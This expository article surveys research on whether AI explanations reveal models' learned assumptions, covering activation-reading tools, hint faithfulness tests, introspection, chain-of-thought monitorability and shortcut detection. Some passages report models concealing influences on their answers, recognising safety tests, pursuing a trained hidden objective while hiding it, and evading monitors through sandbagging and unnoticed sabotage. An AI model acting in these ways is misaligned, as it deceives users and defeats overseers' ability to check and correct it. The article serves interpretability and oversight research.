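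Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Every measure improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model had solved a maths problem. This is probably because such information does little to improve the reconstructions, so other details displace it.

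Directly rewarding accuracy helped, within limits. Bazzani and Mossing used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to compare each description with the input text and its likely continuations, then rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this for 50 extra rounds at the end of training substantially raised the share of accurate claims, but doing it throughout training mostly taught the verbalizer to be vague. They told the judge to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state, so the reward did not directly encourage accuracy in those claims.

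### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and received an answer in Russian. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the NLA descriptions already referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced it.

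They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer well before the model began to use it, and they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language was not English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They later found such examples. This is good evidence because it does not depend on the NLA, though retraining the model without those examples would have tested the cause more directly.

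The case also shows that much of the account came from the researchers. In Chalmers's terms, the descriptions supplied an active judgement, that this user was really a Russian speaker. The standing assumption was more general, roughly that an English question with certain cues calls for an answer in another language. The researchers inferred it by comparing several conversations, then looked for its source in the data.

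### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. The test places the model in a fictional company, where it learns that Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

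A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente's team measured how often models recognised tests across 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the model as aware of the test if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

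This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect such a belief:

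- It was higher on evaluations than on transcripts from real use.
- It rose in all six evaluations they tried when they added a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.
- It fell or stayed the same in eleven evaluations after they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, although several of these differences were small enough to be chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They argue that it might track only the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and that it would then respond to all three changes in the same way. This objection weakens the claim that the model believes it is being tested. But if the model behaved better because of the prompts' artificial style, a developer would still have reason to worry.

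The percentages are not reliable estimates of how often the model was aware that it was being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure detected this awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it, because 50 points are a small sample of a response several thousand words long. Even the descriptions right next to the model's remarks about testing did not mention it.

### Asking questions about activations

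An activation oracle is a language model that answers a user's question about another model's activations, whereas an NLA decides for itself what to mention. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone an assistant had been told to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
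- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

In each case, the researchers knew the correct answer from the text that produced the activations. An oracle's prompt contains the question and placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's own activations at those symbols. Training then rewards correct answers directly, which an NLA's training does not. But researchers can train an oracle this way only on questions whose answers they already know, and it has to generalise from those to any others.

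Karvonen's team tested this on 20 models that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. On another task, in which a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four tasks. This transfer is impressive because the oracles had never received activations from models altered in this way, though they still missed the secret word about four times out of five.

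An oracle can also reach a plausible answer without reading anything new from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers from that text, as any reader could. If someone asked an oracle whether a model treats asthma as protective, it might recover only the word "asthma" and guess how models treat it. This cannot explain the success with secret words, since those words were not in the prompts.

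An oracle's answers may also come from what it learned in its own training. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive subjects. The oracle was built from one of these models, Qwen, so it had already learned the facts it was supposed to extract. It answered even more readily when it received no activations. The post also reports that an oracle could hardly predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. When asked about the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle made one up.

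Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about a memorable brand name. The researchers regard an unprompted description as stronger evidence, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, while an NLA receives no such hint. A researcher can estimate the hint's effect by asking the same question without activations, or with activations from an unrelated text.

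### Causes that the descriptions leave out

A learned assumption usually connects two things, such as asthma and a low risk. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations reveal connections of this kind. The researchers started with odd behaviour by language models in ordinary conversations and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, when a line of code added a number called "min" to a random number below "max", Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the result in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The model had apparently learned to assume that numbers called "min" and "max" set the limits of a range.

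The researchers then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the NLA descriptions stated that one caused the other.

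Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. In their experiments, longer training and better NLAs did not improve predictions of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. If they are right, a perfect translation of the activations would still leave out many causes of the model's behavior, which researchers would have to find by experiment.

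### What a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which of a model's internal states it could put into words. They introduced the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

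$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ estimates their typical effect on the final layer, and the model's ordinary output step then converts this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model is ready to output. Averaging over many texts picks out states that would generally lead the model to output a word, whether or not it does so this time.

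When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. No second language model writes these words, so the lens cannot produce a made-up explanation the way a verbalizer can. But its output is a list of single tokens rather than a proposition.

The researchers intervened on these states to check that the model uses them. Each token has its own direction in a layer, and the researchers can swap the strengths of two directions while leaving everything else unchanged. If a model were working out the capital of France, for example, swapping "France" with "Spain" should make it answer "Madrid". In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had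 not shown before. This shows that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on its internal signs of recognising the test, which is some of the evidence that the NLA study lacked.

In another experiment, the team changed a model's internal states by training it to express ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, although the training had not included that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

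### What never becomes sayable

Gurnee and colleagues call the states that the lens detects the J-space, and they report that most of what a model represents lies outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently, make sense of its input and draw many inferences automatically, but it was worse at more complex reasoning. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its states, but cannot report the much larger amount of processing that happens alongside them.

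Part of this division may come from the lens itself, which covers only concepts that fit in a single token and gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the model. The paper says the lens probably gives only an approximate and incomplete picture of the states that a model can report and reason with. A concept's absence from the lens's results therefore doesn't prove that the model could never express it. Even so, the suppression experiment suggests that a good deal of competent behaviour doesn't depend on the states the lens can find.

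A learned assumption could easily be part of this automatic processing. A language model's parameters could turn a mention of asthma into a lower estimate of risk, as the asthma weight does in the logistic regression. The model's activations would then represent "asthma" before that step and "low risk" after it, but perhaps never the assumption that connects them.

An NLA's verbalizer receives all of a layer's activations, so it can describe more than what the model is about to output. However, it can only translate what those activations encode. If an assumption exists only in the parameters, the verbalizer's description of it is a guess based on its effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information in the activations might be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model with a secret trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to state the trigger, even though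 other techniques could detect it. The reconstructions also miss 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations, which may include something important.

An NLA's descriptions also depend on which layer it reads. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system, an NLA for a layer just before the midpoint referred to such flaws. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but did not connect them with the reward system. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which makes it impractical to cover every word in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts of longer texts to examine.

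For these reasons, finding no mention of an assumption is weak evidence that the model does not rely on it. Editing the input avoids this limitation because it does not depend on translating activations. Renaming "max" and "min" exposed Gemma's assumption, but someone first had to think of changing the names.

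## Do language models truthfully explain their own answers?

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer without first thinking of an edit to test. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Both kinds of self-explanation use ordinary sentences, so in principle they could state an assumption outright, such as "asthma lowers this patient's risk".

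However, these sentences can be plausible without being faithful. A language model that rated a woman's risk as low because of her asthma could cite only her age and normal temperature.

### Planting a reason

Researchers cannot look up a language model's real reasons, but they can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added cues to their questions, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was correct, and found that the cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In April 2025, Anthropic published a study that applied the method to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The test has four steps:

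1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of its explanations mention the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because an explanation needn't mention a hint the model didn't use. The 40 may include a few switches that the hint didn't cause, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

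Some of Anthropic's hints were fairly neutral, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor or placed in what looked like the question's metadata. Others were meant to be more worrying, such as a message that gave the answer and told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system. Averaged over all the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. For the group that included the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

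Explanations that left out the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so the models were not omitting hints to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

Anthropic suspected that the models had little need for their written reasoning on such questions, so it trained Claude to rely on that reasoning more. The training rewarded correct answers to difficult maths and coding problems. At first, Claude mentioned hints more often, with a relative increase of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second, and much more training did not raise it further.

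In another experiment, training created a learned assumption. The team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to, and the models came to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, as if the hinted option were always the one to choose. In most of the test scenarios, they mentioned using the hints in less than 2% of their chains of thought. They often argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, the hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint.

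Anthropic acknowledges that these tests used contrived multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for the models to answer without writing anything down. On a harder task, a model might have to write out the reasoning it depends on.

### Asking the model afterwards

A model might also leave out a hint because it never detected it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with a follow-up question. The study ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the models mentioned the hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes in 99.4% of the same trials. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report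 them.

Both figures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. Mehta's totals imply that 3,008 responses in the main experiment did not mention the hint. Of these, 2,101 gave the right answer and 382 gave the hinted one. A model that worked out the right answer and did not mention the misleading hint may have described its reasoning completely.

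The 99.4% is weak evidence because the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it. Mehta also accepts that asking about hints may have encouraged the models to say yes. The study's numbers conflict too. The follow-up results allow for about 33 denials, but the outcomes table lists 317 responses that followed the hint and then denied noticing it.

Mehta's comparison of different hints is more informative. The models followed a claim about what a textbook said in 40.9% of trials and a claim about what a usually correct user believed in 45.5%. They mentioned the textbook 71.8% of the time but the user only 43.6%. Models therefore seem to disclose some kinds of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion, that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning rather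 than being a fixed property of a model.

### Telling the model to disclose

One possible remedy is to tell models to be open about such influences. Mehta first told them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, which raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint from 20.7% to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. A direct instruction to look for hints and report them raised the share to 100% in the main experiment and to 85–90% in a later one with more types of hint.

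But the models also reported hints that did not exist. When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of 220 responses still reported one. For example, when asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 treated the familiarity of the answer "blue whale" as an implicit suggestion. The true share may be lower, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. The same fault would also inflate the 100% figure.

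The instruction may also have made the hints more persuasive. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 43.6% without the instruction and 27.7% with it, while the share of responses that chose the hinted answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that examining a hint makes it more prominent. But the study did not match questions across the two conditions, so harder questions could explain part of the change.

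A doctor who asked a model to list every questionable influence on its prediction could therefore get a list that includes the asthma entry and several factors that did not affect the prediction, so she would still have to test each one.

### What an omission proves

If a hint changed the answer, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, but the rest of the explanation may still be true. Suppose a language model estimates a 45-year-old woman's risk at 6% and explains that she is young and has a normal temperature. A researcher removes asthma from her record and the estimate rises to 10%, so the explanation should have mentioned asthma. He then restores the asthma and changes her age to 85. The estimate rises to 25%, so her age was a real reason too. If changing her age and temperature had made no difference, both stated reasons would have been false. The hint experiment cannot distinguish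 these cases because it varies only the hint.

Sometimes the stated reasons are clearly an excuse. In one of Mehta's examples, the question was which planet people call the Red Planet, and the hint was that a usually correct user believed it was Jupiter. GPT-5.2 chose Jupiter and cited its Great Red Spot. In response to the follow-up question, it gave the right answer, Mars, and wrote that the hint may have influenced it. GPT-5.2 seems to have cited the spot only to justify the hinted answer.

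Researchers can also test the reasoning by changing it. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a mistake in a crucial step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on that step. If the answer changes, the model did use the text, though the text may still omit other influences. The paper also cites evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful in ordinary use, without planted hints.

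### Predicting the model's other answers

Hint experiments are designed to find failures, so they cannot show how much a reader learns from a typical explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, a property called simulatability.

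They also argue that hint experiments will stop working because better models fall for hints less often. Mehta's results suggest that this had not fully happened by December 2025. The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 45.5% of trials when the hint came from a user. Ordinary mistakes cannot account for most of these choices, because the models chose the hinted wrong answer in only 8.2% of trials when the hint looked like a system message.

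Mayne's team tested 18 models on seven datasets that covered health, business and ethics. For each case, the procedure was:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second, similar case from the same dataset, in which at most two features differ.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the second case. It predicts what the original model will answer to the second.
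4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
5. The original model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Using real cases avoids combinations that make no medical sense, a problem the team found in an earlier method that edited records artificially. The score is called normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}}{1 - \text{accuracy without explanation}}$$

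Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. The explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictor less accurate.

Across the 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, averaged over five predictors. In absolute terms, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results varied by subject, from 42.8% for questions about diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always answer the same question the same way. But a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would score 77.8%, and the explanations achieved only 35.6%.

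#### Does the model know something about itself?

Any reasonable explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. Mayne's team therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They helped more even when the other model was stronger.

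The models' own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over the replacements. For the GPT-5 family, they scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%, so the replacements provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. For the other families, the share was even higher. Readers apparently gain little from these explanations beyond what another competent model would have said about the same answer.

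Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of it could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models wrote none and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. The advantage could also arise without introspection, if a model with the same parameters simply judges the case the same way a second time. If it gives great weight to cholesterol when it predicts heart disease, it will probably also mention cholesterol when asked what matters, without having examined its earlier computation. Its answer would still be useful to a doctor.

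#### Explanations that mislead everyone

The team calls an explanation egregiously unfaithful if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

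GPT-5.2 spared the women in both versions, which suggests a learned assumption about whose lives matter more, but it explained its choice with a neutral principle. Readers would have found that explanation plausible, and only the second version showed that it was wrong.

However, sensitive subjects do not account for most of the misleading explanations. When the models predicted income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. For breast cancer, misleading explanations were about 1.8 times as common when the cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne's team thinks the models are usually struggling to describe how they use technical information, rather than trying to hide a bias.

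An explanation that correctly predicts the model's answers for other patients is good evidence that the model treats them as though asthma were protective. Better prediction does not prove the stronger claim that the explanation describes the model's internal computation, as Rudin objected about the linear model of COMPAS scores.

### Noticing an inserted concept

To test whether a model can report on its internal states, a researcher needs to know what one of those states is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserts a known concept into the model's activations. He asked several Claude models to "Tell me about" a word such as "dust", recorded the activations in one layer, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. He then told the model that someone might insert a thought into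 its activations, added the dust pattern while it responded, and asked whether it noticed anything.

Lindsey counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an inserted thought, and identified the concept. The model also had to report the thought before using the word for the concept. Otherwise, the insertion might have made it write "dust", and it could then have inferred from its own answer that a thought had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes did this. In one response, it denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

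Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. This is a best case, because Lindsey used the layer and the strength of insertion that worked best. He also ran several controls:

- With nothing inserted, the standard versions of the models never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials.
- Inserting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the insertion was not just making it agreeable.
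- Random patterns had to be stronger than real concepts to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.
- In one version, Lindsey invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. It could then have mentioned the inserted word without claiming to detect it, yet it still reported an inserted thought in 18% of trials.

These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as lucky guesses. But the model failed about four times out of five, even though the prompt told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of the concept. He also warns that the model may invent other details, such as how an inserted thought feels.

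In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. Opus 4.1 then described the word as an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it described the word as intentional. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a faithful account must, but the second account was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

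*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced the detection of inserted concepts in open models. It also describes a less impressive explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald have investigated. When the concept of dust is active, for example, an ordinary prompt may look like unlikely text, and the model may report an anomaly for that reason. Rivera and Africa got much higher scores by training models for the task. Their models detected insertions with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts not included in the training, with no false alarms.

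Like training activation oracles, this requires known correct answers, which researchers do not have for an assumption that a model learned from ordinary data. Naming one active concept, such as dust, is also easier than explaining an answer. Lindsey notes that models can fail to describe accurately how they perform calculations, and explaining an answer requires that kind of description.

### Written reasoning in the newest models

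Developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour, and they call how easily they can do this monitorability. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought could contain only true statements and still leave out the fact that a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability has fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card calls the decrease substantial and reports it for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

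When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. These results come largely from experiments in which the researchers asked for concealment, so they do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers from this that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

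That limit will matter less if models can do more without writing anything down, which Anthropic's interpretability team reports is true of Claude Mythos 5.2. The report does not measure how much the model's written reasoning leaves out, but it weakens the hope from Anthropic's 2025 study that harder tasks would force models to write down the reasoning they rely on. A task that once required a chain of thought may no longer require one. OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, and that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on them.

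## Can explanations uncover an assumption nobody was looking for?

A doctor who suspects that a pneumonia model treats asthma as protective can test this by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk goes up or down. A doctor without that suspicion has a harder job. She has to pick asthma out of everything the model might have learned, look at patients for whom it matters, and recognise the pattern as a mistake.

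The number of possibilities grows quickly when features are combined. A table with 50 features has 50 single features to test, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Nobody could list all the possibilities for photographs or text.

Most tests of explanations check only whether they reveal something the researcher already knows about. A researcher who plants a hint, for example, knows exactly which words to look for in the explanation. Caruana's team did discover that their model assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, but they could read that model directly.

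### A tag in the corner of the photograph

One well-known discovery comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two image classifiers that were both good at recognising horses. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier called a Fisher vector model. Both had learned from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to the people around him.

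The team used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps for both models. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The tags were distinctive of horse photographs, but nobody had noticed them because people rarely look through a whole dataset of this size.

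To confirm that the older model relied on the tag, Lapuschkin's team cut it out of horse photographs. The model became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Finding the tag this way required an expert to look at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. The team therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps first:

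1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, such as all the horses.
2. Group the heatmaps by how similar they are.
3. Have a person look at each group and work out what the model was using.

The second step doesn't require choosing the number of groups beforehand. In a common form of the technique, $W_{ij}$ is the similarity between heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $W$. The matrix $D - W$ has one eigenvalue close to zero for each well-separated group. Suppose two heatmaps highlight the corner and two highlight the centre, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

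SpRAy found four groups among the older model's horse photographs. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it relied on the tag, which SpRAy had not been programmed to look for.

SpRAy also identified a group of heatmaps showing that the neural network was using padding at the edges of photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads any other shape, and in photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The team had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding. Changing how the software added it strongly affected the network's output.

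Both assumptions arose from ordinary training, so these were real discoveries. They were also favourable cases, because both cues were visible and near the edge of the picture, where no horse or aeroplane would normally be. Nobody knows how many other assumptions SpRAy missed, because there is no complete list of what the two models had learned.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

Researchers can measure how often explanations fail to reveal a shortcut if they plant the shortcuts themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, to assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and to identify a dog's breed. To plant a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a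 single class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might have the tag.

They then checked that each model used its shortcut. They took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how many the model now assigned to the shortcut's class. If more than 85% switched, they called the model a shortcut model. A normal model had to stay below 10% for all three shortcuts.

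The study tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heatmaps. A method called TCAV measured how much a model's predictions depended on concepts the user had named. Influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

The team measured how similar two heatmaps looked on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0. They made three main comparisons:

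- **Known shortcut:** the shortcut model's heatmap for an image with the shortcut, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the shortcut model's heatmap for an ordinary image, compared with a normal model's heatmap for the same image. A high score is bad, because nothing would alert the user.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's heatmap for an image with the shortcut, compared with the ideal heatmap. A high score is bad, because the heatmap blames something the model ignores.

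For the hospital tag, two of the methods scored as follows:

| Comparison | Hands, plain gradients | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, plain gradients | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal model's heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better than the shortcut model's. A user who saw a highlighted tag would have learned almost nothing about which model she had. No attribution method reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

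Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no useful warning of an unknown shortcut. The plain-gradient heatmaps did differ between the two models, with similarity scores of 0.37 and 0.42, which are weak or fairly weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But a hospital with only one model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with, and heatmaps from two normal models might also differ.

When the user named the shortcut as a concept, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When she tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for the shortcut model and the normal model were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions ranked more training images containing the shortcut near the top when the model relied on it, but the user had to start from a test image that also contained it.

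This result conflicts less with Lapuschkin's than it seems to, because a heatmap can highlight a tag only if the image contains one. Lapuschkin's team examined every horse photograph, including the one in five that had a tag, whereas Adebayo's test of an unknown shortcut used only images without the shortcut. A developer who can run SpRAy on the training data is therefore in a better position to find a shortcut than a hospital that buys the finished model and tests it on its own X-rays.

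*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score comparable across all types of explanation. But even if an explanation contains enough information to expose a shortcut, someone still has to notice it.

Adebayo's team tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Each rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

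| What participants saw | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV rated it one point lower than the normal model, so these explanations may have made them a little more suspicious. But they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily deploy a model with that rating. Seeing influential training images led people to lower their ratings of both models equally, which suggests that they became more doubtful in general rather than detecting the shortcut.

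### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers test whether hidden traits of language models can be discovered by running auditing games, in which investigators try to identify something that another team has trained into a model. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game with a hidden objective concerning reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models can make consistent errors, which a language model may learn to exploit.

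Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the game's target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective in two stages:

1. The model trained on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor.
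2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

An investigator could notice the model adding chocolate to recipes just by asking for them. To win, she had to find the objective behind all its odd habits, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly.

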